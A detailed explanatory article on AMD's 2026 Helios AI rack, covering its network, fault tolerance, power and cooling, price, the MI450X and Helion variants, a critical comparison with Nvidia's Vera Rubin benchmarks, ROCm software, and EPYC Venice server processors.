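The network cards connect directly to the GPUs over short UALink links, so traffic between racks never passes through the CPU. Customers who want a cheaper network can use standard PCI Express connections, which leave room for only two cards per GPU instead of three. According to StorageReview, AMD simulated a training run on 8,000 GPUs and found that the third card shortened it by about 13%.

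Outside the rack, data travels over standard Ethernet with newer protocols designed for AI clusters. One of these, MRC, spreads a transfer over several paths. OpenAI developed it with AMD and other companies. GPUs in different racks exchange messages and can't read each other's memory as if it were their own, so a program has to treat each rack as a separate machine.

The next table compares the four paths at their peak speeds in one direction.

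| Where the data is | Speed | Time to move 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM4 | 23,300 GB/s | 0.04 ms |
| Another GPU in the rack | 1,800 GB/s | 0.6 ms |
| A GPU in another rack | 300 GB/s | 3.3 ms |
| The CPU's memory | 128 GB/s | 7.8 ms |

A Helios GPU can receive data from a GPU in another rack more than twice as fast as from the CPU in its own tray. AMD's design uses most of the GPU's connections for traffic between GPUs and relatively few for the CPU. This suits training and the serving of very large models, where GPUs mostly exchange data with each other.

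### Faults and shared racks

A machine with 72 GPUs and thousands of high-speed connections will have frequent faults, and a training run can last for weeks. AMD designed the scale-up network to keep running with less bandwidth when a part fails. A GPU that loses one of its 36 links loses about 3% of its bandwidth. Every GPU loses about 8% if one of the 12 switches fails, and about 17% if a whole switch tray fails. In each case the hardware reroutes the traffic automatically and the program continues.

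A failed GPU or compute tray is more serious because part of the program's data is lost. The program then has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. To limit the damage, operators can divide a rack into what AMD calls virtual pods, each with one or more compute trays. A fault in one pod doesn't stop work in the others. The pods also keep customers apart, since a program in one pod can't access another pod's memory. The network can encrypt traffic between GPUs as well.

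An operator can also split each GPU into as many as eight parts. In theory, a single rack could then serve 576 separate customers, though few buyers are likely to use such an expensive scale-up network that way.

### Power, cooling and maintenance

A Helios rack draws between 225 and 245 kilowatts, depending on workload. That is about 3.4 kilowatts per GPU at the top of the range, including the GPU's share of the CPUs, switches and network cards. A vertical metal bar at the back of the cabinet distributes the power at 50 volts. At such a low voltage, 245 kilowatts requires about 4,900 amperes, and the bar itself needs liquid cooling.

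About 385 liters of coolant flow through the rack every minute. AMD says the coolant carries away roughly 89% of the heat. If it is mostly water, it leaves the rack about 8 degrees Celsius warmer than it entered. The other 11%, up to 27 kilowatts, goes into the room's air, so a data center still needs substantial air cooling.

Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, worked with AMD on a plan for buildings that house Helios. Gadget's *Build an AI factory without blowing a fuse* reports that the plan allows up to 246 kilowatts per rack and groups racks into clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts, enough for about 42 racks at full power. The companies say the plan's cooling systems remove up to 84% of the heat, a little below AMD's figure for the rack. At full load, the building would use about 12% more electricity than the computers alone. The plan covers both old and new buildings,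 but Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* notes that the wide cabinet differs from the 19-inch format long standard in enterprise computing.

Each tray weighs around 170 pounds (77 kilograms), according to StorageReview, so the 24 trays together weigh about 1.85 metric tons, not counting the cabinet, the power equipment and the coolant. The data, power and coolant connections at the back of a tray all join when it slides into place, so a technician doesn't have to connect any cables by hand. Sliding in a switch tray joins 1,728 pairs of electrical contacts at once, which takes about 690 pounds of force. The technician applies this force with lever handles nearly as wide as the tray.

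AMD says a technician can replace a tray without draining the coolant while the other 23 keep running. Sensors detect leaks and report their location. The rack has spare power supplies, and capacitors hold enough energy for an orderly shutdown if the building loses power. These features matter to buyers because downtime is very expensive.

### The reported price

Mujtaba reported three days before the launch that a Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU with the rest of the rack included. This is a press figure, not an AMD list price. The actual price will depend on the rack's builder, the order size, and the buyer's choice of CPU, memory and network cards.

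When AMD showed a Helios rack at an OCP conference in October 2025, TechRadar had reported a much lower value of roughly $3 million. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, so the difference isn't good evidence that AMD raised its price. Neither includes the building, the cooling plant or the electricity.

### The MI450X: the same GPU with less memory

On November 12, 2026, AMD announced a second GPU for Helios, the MI450X, which is different from the "MI450" that AMD's executives had been discussing with investors. It has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in eight stacks. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it has the same arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and network links as the MI455X. A rack of 72 would have 20.7 terabytes of memory, a third less than the original MI455X rack.

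The MI450X needs HBM4 that runs about 50% faster than the MI455X's because it has to reach the same total bandwidth, 23.3 terabytes per second, with eight stacks instead of 12. Each stack has to deliver about 2.9 terabytes per second, compared with 1.9 on the MI455X.

AMD says it reduced the memory because some customers don't need 432 gigabytes. According to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти*, AMD said that when a workload fits in the smaller memory, the MI450X can reach the same speed and response time at a lower running cost. Peddie expects it to cost less to buy too, though AMD gave no price or availability date.

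Memory supply may be another reason. HBM was scarce in 2026, and the stacks for two MI455X chips are enough for three MI450X chips. AMD would gain from this only if it could get enough of the faster stacks.

Very large models need more MI450X chips than MI455X chips because the MI450X has less memory. Kimi K3's weights, for example, would need at least five MI450X chips instead of four MI455X chips, and those five would have only about 40 gigabytes left for conversations. A full rack of either chip can easily hold the weights, but a rack of MI450X chips has less room for long conversations and simultaneous users. AMD's MI400 family also includes the MI430X, a scientific computing chip that does not go into Helios.

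### Helion: a separate rack for CPUs

AMD introduced another rack design, Helion, on October 12, 2026. Helios trains and runs AI models on GPUs, while Helion is mainly for the other work of AI agents, which needs CPUs, such as running the programs they write, searching files and using business software.

The largest version of Helion has 128 Venice processors with 256 cores each, or 32,768 cores in total, 19 times as many as the reference Helios rack. HotHardware's *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* describes this version as a companion to Helios. An agent's programs would run in the Helion rack and send requests to a model in the Helios rack. The pairing fits Lisa Su's forecast that data centers will need nearly as many CPUs as GPUs. Helios has only one CPU for every four GPUs, so most of the additional CPUs would have to go into other machines.

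A second version of Helion is for businesses that want everything in one cabinet. It combines CPUs with up to 16 MI350P GPUs, which are smaller and older than the MI455X. Helion uses a standard-width Open Rack cabinet, about half as wide as the Helios cabinet, and AMD says it can use air or liquid cooling, so it suits many existing data centers that couldn't take a Helios rack.

AMD won't sell Helion racks itself and plans to give the specification to OCP so that other companies can build them. It first told reporters the racks would be available in the first half of 2027, then moved the date up to November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* (2026).

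## How Helios compares with Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack

The direct rival to Helios is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs and reached customers in 2026. *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, calls this the first GPU generation in which AMD has matched the specifications of Nvidia's top rack. AMD claims a lead in speed and cost, based mostly on published specifications and computer models, plus one speed test that it ran itself.

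### The two racks on paper

The table uses each company's published peak figures. LeMagIT's *Infrastructure IA : AMD dévoile Helios, sa réponse au DGX de Nvidia* (2026) collects most of the figures for Nvidia's rack. Network speeds are totals for both directions.

| Measure | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and CPUs | 72 and 18 | 72 and 36 | Half as many CPUs |
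| Peak FP4 speed, dense | 2.9 exaflops | 2.52 exaflops | 15% more |
| Peak FP4 speed, as Nvidia markets it | 2.9 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops | 19% less |
| Peak FP8 speed | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops | 15% more |
| HBM4 capacity | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 50% more |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 1.68 PB/s | 1.58 PB/s | 6% more |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | Same |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 43.2 TB/s | 28.8 TB/s | 50% more |
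| Maximum power per GPU | 2,500 W | 2,300 W | 9% more |
| Price | $5–5.5 million (press report) | No list price | Unknown |

The GPU power limits come from a brochure by AMD (2026) and from Schilling, in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. At those limits, the GPUs alone would draw 180 kilowatts in Helios and about 166 in Nvidia's rack. Helios would do about 6% more dense FP4 arithmetic per watt of GPU power than Nvidia's rack. The price is the one Mujtaba reported in July.

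Memory is AMD's most solid advantage because no test is needed to confirm it. Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, compared with 288 for each Rubin GPU. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, Nvidia advertises 75 terabytes of "fast memory" per rack, but 54 terabytes of that is LPDDR5X, a slower type that belongs to the CPUs. The reference Helios rack has less in total, 49 terabytes including 18 of CPU memory, but CPU memory is far too slow to replace HBM during decode.

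AMD's leads in memory capacity and scale-out bandwidth depend on the customer choosing the more expensive options. A Helios rack with the cheaper MI450X GPU has 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, the same as Nvidia's rack. A Helios rack with two network cards per GPU instead of three has 28.8 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth, also the same as Nvidia's.

### What AMD compared

#### The 15% lead in computing speed

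AMD divided the peak FP4 speed of its GPU, about 40 petaflops, by 35 petaflops for Nvidia's. The 35-petaflop figure is Nvidia's dense rate, which assumes the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia markets the rack at 3.6 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per GPU. Burke describes that as a sparse rate, meaning it counts work the chip can skip when some of the numbers are zero. How much of the higher rate a customer gets depends on the model and the software, so AMD's choice of the dense figure is reasonable, though its GPU would be behind Nvidia's if the comparison used the sparse one.

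TechRadar wondered whether AMD had counted each of Nvidia's two-die GPUs as one chip or two. The 2.52 exaflops in the table equals 72 complete GPUs at 35 petaflops each, so AMD counted each GPU as one chip.

The two companies also use different four-bit formats, though both store numbers in small blocks that share a scaling factor. AMD's figure uses MXFP4, an industry standard with 32 numbers in a block, while Nvidia's own NVFP4 puts 16 in a block and uses a more precise scaling factor. Equal speeds in the two formats therefore don't guarantee equally accurate answers. At 16-bit precision, which many training runs still use for some calculations, AMD claims a larger lead of 26%.

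#### Throughput and tokens per dollar

AMD calculated its memory and networking percentages by dividing one published specification by another. Its claims about how fast Helios runs an AI model rely on more assumptions.

In its launch slides, AMD showed Helios producing 15%, 12% and 10% more tokens per GPU than Vera Rubin at three levels of interactivity. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. An operator can raise it by serving fewer users at once, but this lowers the rack's total output. The workload was Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request. According to the footnotes in AMD's launch post (2026), AMD modelled the Helios results and compared them with Nvidia's own modelled figures, so neither company's numbers came from running the workload on a rack.

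AMD also claims that Helios delivers "up to 30% more tokens per dollar". According to a footnote in the launch press release, *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD based this figure on the modelled throughput and projected hourly costs for each GPU. AMD didn't publish those costs, but the three throughput gains average about 12%, so to reach 30% it must have assumed that an hour on a Helios GPU would cost roughly 14% less than an hour on a Rubin GPU. More than half of the claimed advantage therefore comes from a price forecast.

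AMD's largest claimed gain, up to 34 times the throughput, is over its own previous GPU, the MI355X. AMD based this figure on measurements and calculations with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model, and the gain was only fourfold at the least favorable of the three levels of interactivity. Peak FP4 speed also rose fourfold, so the bigger gains must come from something else, probably in large part from linking 72 GPUs instead of eight.

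AMD recommends adding a Cerebras machine for customers who want the fastest possible answers. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has only 44 gigabytes of memory but about 900 times the memory bandwidth of AMD's MI455X. The two companies modelled a system that divides the work of running the trillion-parameter model Kimi 2.6 between their machines. They estimated that it would produce up to five times as many tokens per kilowatt as Cerebras machines alone, at a similar speed per user. They did not compare the combined system with Vera Rubin.

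### Why delivered speed is lower than peak speed

A GPU reaches its peak speed only when every arithmetic unit has data to work on in every cycle. At peak, AMD's MI455X can do about 1,730 FP4 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A byte holds two four-bit weights, and each weight needs a multiplication and an addition for each token, so one byte supplies four operations per token. To keep its arithmetic units from waiting for memory, the GPU would have to process about 430 tokens with every weight it reads. The same calculation gives about 400 tokens for Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

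Prefill easily meets this condition, but decode usually doesn't. A 15% lead in peak arithmetic may therefore do little to speed up users' answers, while a 6% lead in memory bandwidth may matter more than it seems to.

Even programs with plenty to calculate run below a chip's peak speed. In AMD's own FP4 test, the MI455X reached only half its peak. TechRadar suggests that Nvidia may sustain more of its peak because of its CPU, larger pool of memory and more mature networking software, but offers no measurements.

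The scale-up networks also have the same peak bandwidth, but they may perform differently. Tom's Hardware expects the performance penalty from using Ethernet to matter most in large training jobs, when all 72 GPUs have to work in step (*AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, 2026). AMD's bandwidth test can't settle this because it used only four GPUs, according to the endnotes to AMD's slides. AMD also tested one Vulcano network card, which reached 190 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, 95% of its peak.

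Software can matter more than any of these hardware differences. DeepSeek V4, a large open model, ran very poorly on AMD's MI355X when it first came out in 2026. AMD (2026) reported in June that its engineers had made the model more than 100 times faster on the same chips in under a month. The gain was that large mostly because the first version was so slow, but a buyer who judged the chip by the model's speed in its first week would still have badly underestimated the hardware.

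### Benchmark results up to December 2026

No independent benchmark of Helios seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Vera Rubin has several results, and AMD has compared one of them with its own laboratory measurement.

#### MLPerf and AMD's October test

MLPerf is a set of standard AI tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies run the tests on their own machines under common rules and submit the results for review. Vera Rubin first appeared in the September 2026 inference round, version 6.1. AMD did not enter Helios in that round. Schilling reported that AMD's entries used MI355X, MI350X and MI350P chips, with up to 512 MI355X GPUs in one system.

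Nvidia lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for one Vera Rubin rack running the model DeepSeek-R1, or about 16,435 per GPU. According to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*, AMD ran the same test on Helios in its own laboratory in October and measured 21,333 tokens per second per GPU, 30% more than Nvidia's result.

AMD's result is better evidence than its July claims because AMD's and Nvidia's numbers both come from working hardware running the same model. The comparison still has weaknesses. Nvidia submitted its result for review by MLCommons in September, while AMD ran its test later, when Nvidia's number was already public. Nvidia may have improved its software since its submission. Both companies also used the test's "Offline" setting, in which all requests are available from the start and no user is waiting for an answer. PCQuest advises buyers to also consider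 response times, accuracy and the number of simultaneous users.

In November's training round, Nvidia entered 1,024 Rubin GPUs in 16 racks, while the largest AMD system had 128 MI355X GPUs, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Helios was absent again, so AMD's claims about training have even less support than those about inference.

#### SemiAnalysis and the early customers

SemiAnalysis, the firm that had predicted delays to Helios, runs a public benchmark called InferenceX. The firm's *About InferenceX* describes it as independent of chip makers and reproducible by others. One part measures requests of fixed length, and another, AgentX, imitates a coding agent working through a long conversation in many steps. The benchmark runs continuously because software changes too quickly for occasional tests to stay accurate.

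InferenceX would be a good test of Helios because it shows throughput at many levels of interactivity instead of just one. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, AMD has committed to providing results in 2026 for the MI455X in its full 72-GPU configuration.

Early users of the MI455X have described their experience but haven't published speeds. In AMD's launch slides, an engineering director at Meta said that the core tests of PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming framework, ran successfully on the chip. The head of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, said that models ran without changes and that the larger memory handled three times as many simultaneous users, but the quotation doesn't include the baseline for that comparison. These statements are evidence that ordinary AI software works on the new chip, but they can't be used to rank it against Nvidia's.

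#### How the choice of test changes the result

Vera Rubin's benchmark results depend heavily on how the benchmark is designed. Every row below compares it with Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, usually the GB300 rack.

| Test | What it measures | Vera Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference, DeepSeek-R1, Offline | Tokens per second per GPU | 1.75 times |
| MLPerf Training | Training speed per GPU | Up to 2 times |
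| MLPerf Inference, Nvidia's best result | Throughput | Up to 3.7 times |
| CoreWeave's measurement | Tokens per megawatt | 10 times |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3, preliminary | Throughput per watt at equal response speed | More than 10 times |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro, early result | Throughput per megawatt | Up to 30 times |

The first row is calculated from Nvidia's listing, in which 288 GB300 GPUs produced 2,705,130 tokens per second, or 9,393 each. The 3.7-fold gain comes from Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* gives the training and Endpoints results and notes that MLCommons had not yet confirmed the Kimi K3 figure. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, published its figure as the first measurement of a working Vera Rubin rack and expects to improve on it.

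AMD claims a 30% lead in the test where Vera Rubin improved least on its predecessor. Nvidia's large gains come from tests that reward fast responses or long agent sessions, and from measuring performance per unit of power rather than per GPU. Helios might also do well in those tests, but a result from the Offline setting can't show that. This matters because AMD itself expects the most growth from AI agents.

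### Nvidia's response

Nvidia has argued that buyers should look at how much work a data center gets from a fixed supply of electricity. In the week AMD launched Helios, Nvidia released technical details of its Vera CPU to support that argument, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*. Nvidia doesn't appear to have answered AMD's percentages directly.

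Nvidia published the fullest version in August in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, the source of the AgentX figure in the table. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the AgentX results. Nvidia also claimed a cost per token up to 35 times lower than that of its GB300 rack. It credited the large scale-up network and software designed together with the chips, and said its power management could fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply. In its November results, Nvidia called the Vera Rubin rack "the most versatile and advanced computing platform ever built".

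These comparisons are all with older Nvidia hardware, so they don't refute AMD's claims, but they do give reason to question its choice of measure. If electricity limits a customer's expansion, tokens per megawatt matter more than tokens per GPU, and AMD hasn't published a measured tokens-per-megawatt figure for Helios.

The two companies had a similar argument in March 2026 about their previous products. Nvidia used InferenceX data to show its GB300 rack far ahead of its competitors. AMD replied in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) that the MI355X often matched or beat Nvidia's chip when both ran in the same operating mode.

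Nvidia's record gives some reason to take its projections seriously. In 2024 it predicted that Blackwell would be up to 30 times faster at inference than the previous generation, and many analysts were skeptical. SemiAnalysis later tested the hardware, with Nvidia providing access to many of the machines, and concluded that Nvidia had promised too little. AMD has no such record yet for projections about a complete rack, because Helios is its first.

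### A worked example of tokens per dollar

The cost of a token depends on the rack's price, lifespan, electricity cost and output. The following estimate for Helios takes the output from AMD's October result and assumes, for now, that the rack is always busy.

1. The rack costs $5.25 million, the middle of the reported range. Spread over four years, or 35,040 hours, that is about $150 an hour.
2. The rack draws 245 kilowatts, and cooling and other losses add 12%. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $22 an hour.
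3. At 21,333 tokens per second, 72 GPUs produce about 5.53 billion tokens an hour.
4. Dividing 5.53 billion tokens by $172 gives about 32 million tokens per dollar, or 3.1 cents per million tokens.

The true cost would be higher, since the estimate leaves out the building, the network between racks, staff and interest. The estimate is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

| Changed assumption | Tokens per dollar | Change |
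|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 million | |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 28.5 million | −11% |
| The rack costs 20% more | 27.4 million | −15% |
| The rack lasts three years instead of four | 24.9 million | −23% |
| The rack delivers half the throughput | 16.1 million | −50% |

Throughput affects the result most and is the least certain number. Halving it is plausible, because a service that is busy only half the time would do so, and a limit on how long users wait for answers could too. Electricity is only about 13% of the cost here, so power matters more as a limit on how many racks a site can run than as an expense.

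Nvidia hasn't published a price for its Vera Rubin rack, so a cost comparison with Helios depends on assumptions. If the two racks cost the same to buy and run, Helios would produce 30% more tokens per dollar, based on AMD's October result. If only the running costs are equal, Nvidia's rack would match Helios on tokens per dollar at a purchase price of about $3.9 million. That price rises to about $4.6 million if Helios is only 12% faster, as AMD's July model suggested. Nvidia's previous racks cost more than $3 million, so either price is plausible for the new one. Nvidia could also cut prices, since its gross margin was about 75% in the latest quarter.

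### CUDA, ROCm and AI-written software

These estimates all assume that the customer's software runs well on AMD's chips. Besides CUDA itself, Nvidia has the advantage of the huge number of kernels that programmers have written and tuned for its hardware over almost two decades. Kernels are the small programs that carry out each step of a model on a GPU. A kernel written for Nvidia's hardware usually needs changes to run on AMD's, and often needs a redesign to run fast.

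Many customers never see this layer because they write in PyTorch or serve models with open programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which choose the right kernels for the chip. All three worked on the MI455X at its launch, at least in early form. OpenAI writes kernels in Triton, its own programming language, which can target both companies' GPUs. It is also working with AMD to tune GPT-class models for Helios.

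Harder problems appear when a model has to run across many GPUs. A SemiWiki forum summary of SemiAnalysis's early-2026 tests put AMD at least six months behind in open-source software for this purpose. AMD's chips could use individual techniques well, such as FP4 arithmetic or spreading experts over many GPUs, but had difficulty combining them. Those tests involved the MI355X, but Helios depends on the same combinations, and the software has more to coordinate in a 72-GPU rack.

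#### ROCm.ai

AMD plans to catch up partly by using AI. In July 2026 it announced ROCm.ai, an addition to ROCm that helps coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Cursor write code for AMD's GPUs. ROCm.ai includes Hyperloom, a tool that tunes AI programs automatically. O'Donnell reports that ROCm.ai can also help convert code from CUDA.

AMD claimed that a preview version of ROCm.ai made inference 3.3 times faster on average than ROCm 7.0 and training 2.4 times faster. Each figure is an average over three models on a server with eight MI355X GPUs. The inference comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ROCm.ai. For DeepSeek-R1, the older software was from September 2025 and the newer from June 2026, so the gain includes nine months of general improvements. For GLM-5, AMD switched to a different serving program.

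#### Claude's weekend on AMD hardware

Anthropic gave another example at the same event. An engineer left its AI model, Claude, to adapt and tune a workload on an MI355X over a weekend without supervision. By Monday, according to O'Donnell, the workload was running and its performance was steadily improving. The Straits Times gives a slightly different account, in which Claude set up AMD's servers by itself. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told the audience that "anyone, human or AI, can now build real models on your platform".

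If a model can do in a weekend what used to take a team of specialists much longer, CUDA's long head start matters less, particularly to an AI laboratory with a few very large workloads to move. But the example involved the older MI355X, not Helios, and the published accounts don't include a final speed or a comparison with Nvidia. Anthropic was also not a neutral source, since it had announced a large agreement with AMD the day before. The two companies are now using Claude to improve ROCm more broadly.

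AI agents can tune Nvidia's software just as well. Hardwareluxx reported that coding agents now help monitor and adjust kernels, and that software made a considerable difference in the November MLPerf training round. On unchanged hardware, AMD's results had improved by about 20% and Nvidia's by between 20% and 85%, depending on the model.

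## July to November 2026: the EPYC Venice processors

AMD designed Venice for ordinary servers as well as for Helios, and 22 of the 31 models on its first price list don't fit the socket in a Helios tray. AMD unveiled the family alongside Helios in July 2026 and published prices on September 29. On November 10, it announced that the models for the larger socket were generally available and that server makers were shipping systems with them.

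Venice belongs to the EPYC 9006 series, AMD's sixth generation of server processors. It replaces Turin, which launched in October 2024 with up to 192 cores. XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 "Venice" to 256 Cores* divides the new series into four families. The sockets are called SP7 and SP8.

| Family | Codename | Cores | Memory | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9006 SP7 | Venice | 64 to 256 | 16 channels of DDR5 | November 2026 |
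| 9006 SP8 | Venice | 8 to 128 | 8 channels of DDR5 | First half of 2027 |
| 9006X SP7 | Venice-X | Up to 96, with extra cache | 16 channels of DDR5 | Second half of 2027 |
| 9006 LP | Verano | A host processor for AI racks | Low-power memory | Second half of 2027 |

The last digit of a model number, 6, indicates the generation. An F at the end marks a model tuned for high clock speed, and a P marks one that works only in single-processor servers.

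### The Zen 6 core and the smaller Zen 6c

Every processor in the series uses the Zen 6 core design. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* describes it as an expansion of Zen 5, which was a complete redesign. The core can still start eight instructions per clock cycle, but AMD enlarged many of the parts that keep it supplied with work. For example, the cache of already decoded instructions can deliver 18 small operations per cycle, up from 12. The core also has 352 general-purpose registers, the slots that hold numbers in use, compared with 240 in Zen 5.

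Other changes help small AI models that run on the CPU without a GPU. Zen 6 can calculate directly with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which Zen 5 had to convert first, and it has new instructions for 8-bit integers.

AMD has published several figures for how much more work the new core does per clock cycle. ServerNews' *AMD EPYC Venice 9006* reports a gain of 20% in general and 31% for AI tasks. Tom's Hardware reports an average gain of 27% across business, cloud and AI programs, which AMD measured by running 16 cores of each generation at the same fixed frequency. The 16 new cores fit on one chiplet, while the 16 old ones had to communicate across two, so the 27% includes a benefit from the new layout.

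An enthusiast found a smaller gain by comparing a leaked single-core Geekbench result for the 256-core Venice with one for a Zen 5 desktop chip, both at 4.1 gigahertz. Venice scored 2,847 under Linux and the Zen 5 chip scored 2,483, a difference of 15%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5*. The two machines had very different memory and cache, so this is only a rough check on AMD's number.

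Zen 6c is a compact version of the Zen 6 core. It has the same internal design and runs the same software, but uses less space and power and reaches 4.1 gigahertz instead of 5.3. Intel's small "efficiency" cores, by contrast, have a different design from its large cores.

### How AMD gets to 256 cores

AMD puts the cores on compute chiplets, up to eight per processor. Each chiplet holds either 12 fast Zen 6 cores or 32 compact Zen 6c cores, so the largest processors have 96 or 256 cores. Turin's chiplets held eight or 16 cores. TSMC makes Venice's chiplets on N2P, an improved version of its 2-nanometer process. Compared with N3E, one of TSMC's 3-nanometer processes, N2P gives 18% more speed at the same power or uses 36% less power at the same speed.

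Each chiplet also has its own L3 cache, the largest cache on the processor, with 4 megabytes per core. A 12-core chiplet has 48 megabytes and a 32-core chiplet has 128, which gives the 256-core model 1 gigabyte in total. AMD's previous compact core had only 2 megabytes per core, so programs that needed a lot of cache often ran better on the larger core, but Venice mostly removes that disadvantage.

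AMD can also switch off some of a chiplet's cores and keep all of its cache. XPU.pub cites the EPYC 9176F, which has only 16 cores but 192 megabytes of L3 cache. It probably uses four chiplets with four working cores each. Such a model suits software that companies license by the core, because a few very fast cores cost less to license than many slow ones.

On SP7, two other dies in the middle of the package handle memory and external connections. Turin had one such die, and adding a second made room for four more memory channels.

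#### Venice-X

AMD will sell Venice-X for programs that need more cache than any normal chiplet has. It has 96 Zen 6 cores and an extra cache die under each compute chiplet. Hardwareluxx's *Verano und Venice-X* reports that each chiplet has 48 megabytes of ordinary cache and 96 stacked below, which makes 144 per chiplet and 1,152 across all eight. Genoa-X, which AMD sold two generations ago, had the same number of cores and the same amount of cache, but Venice-X raises the clock speed from 3.7 to 5.3 gigahertz and more than triples the memory bandwidth. Likely buyers include chip companies, whose design software benefits from large caches, and engineers who run physical simulations.

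No Venice-X model uses Zen 6c. The simplest explanation is that buyers of these processors want fast cores more than many cores. ASCII.jp's *4つのプラットフォームで全方位を制す、AMD「EPYC 9006」のラインナップ全貌とZen 6/6cの実装戦略* (2026) suggests another explanation, that AMD may already be stacking cache on the Zen 6c chiplet, which appears from photographs to be too small to hold 128 megabytes of cache beside the cores. But Tom's Hardware had reported in July that the 256-core model's cache was not stacked.

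### Memory bandwidth and PCI Express

AMD advertises 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for an SP7 processor. The figure follows from the number of memory channels, their width and their speed. Each DDR5 channel carries 64 bits, or 8 bytes, at a time. With the fastest modules it makes 12.8 billion transfers per second:

16 channels × 8 bytes × 12.8 billion transfers per second = 1,638 billion bytes per second

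AMD lists the same 1,638 gigabytes per second on its specification page for the 256-core EPYC 9996. Turin had 12 channels at half the transfer rate, for 614 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth is now 2.7 times Turin's, while the maximum number of cores has risen by a third, so bandwidth per core has doubled from 3.2 to 6.4 gigabytes per second.

Reaching 1.6 terabytes per second requires a newer type of module called an MRDIMM. It has two sets of memory chips and alternates between them, so it can send data twice as fast as either set could alone. With conventional modules, which run at 8 billion transfers per second, the same processor gets 1,024 gigabytes per second. In AMD's tests, the faster modules sped up the weather model WRF by 29% and GROMACS, which simulates molecules, by 11%. Both gains were smaller than the 60% increase in bandwidth, so neither program's speed depended on memory bandwidth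 alone.

Venice is also the first server CPU to support version 6.0 of PCI Express, the standard connection to GPUs, network cards and drives. Each lane carries 64 gigabits per second, twice the rate of version 5.0. AMD originally said that single-processor Venice systems would have up to 128 lanes. ServerNews' *AMD раскрыла цены всех процессоров EPYC Venice 9006* reported AMD's later correction that SP8 has 128 lanes but SP7 has only 96. A storage server with many drives could therefore be better off with SP8, the smaller socket.

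### SP7, SP8 and the price list

SP7 is for large data centers that want the most computing per rack. SP8 has half as many memory channels and at most 128 cores, but its processors use 130 to 400 watts, and the cheapest costs $700. Reports disagree about whether SP8 supports MRDIMMs. IT之家's *AMD 霄龙 9006 系列服务器 CPU 发布* says it doesn't, but ServerNews gives a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second, which eight channels can reach only with MRDIMMs. ASCII.jp also lists MRDIMMs for SP8, so IT之家 is probably mistaken.

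The table shows some of the 31 models. Prices are AMD's list prices per processor for orders of 1,000, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD drops an EPYC $15,000, 256-core beast* and IT之家 reported in September. The 9686F's clock speed is the one AMD announced in November, when it raised the limit from 5.0 gigahertz.

| Model | Socket | Cores | Top clock speed | L3 cache | Default power | List price | Price per core |
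|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | SP7 | 256 | 4.1 GHz | 1,024 MB | 600 W | $14,904 | $58 |
| 9756 | SP7 | 128 | 4.0 GHz | 512 MB | 500 W | $12,498 | $98 |
| 9686F | SP7 | 96 | 5.3 GHz | 384 MB | 500 W | $11,434 | $119 |
| 9G76 (in Helios) | SP7 | 96 | 4.8 GHz | 384 MB | 500 W | $11,622 | $121 |
| 9586F | SP7 | 64 | 5.0 GHz | 384 MB | 500 W | $9,701 | $152 |
| 9746 | SP8 | 128 | 4.0 GHz | 512 MB | 400 W | $11,679 | $91 |
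| 9016 | SP8 | 8 | 4.8 GHz | 48 MB | 130 W | $700 | $88 |

The 9996 costs only $91 more than Turin's 192-core flagship did at launch, so the price per core falls from $77 to $58. TechRadar's *AMD's 256-core monster EPYC CPU is its most expensive processor ever launched* warns against reading much into this, because large customers negotiate discounts and AMD can raise the prices they actually pay while leaving its list price almost unchanged.

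### Three jobs for a server CPU

In its July announcement, AMD (2026) sorted data center CPUs by three jobs: running ordinary business services, directing GPUs as a host node, and running sandboxes for AI agents. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without affecting the rest of the machine.

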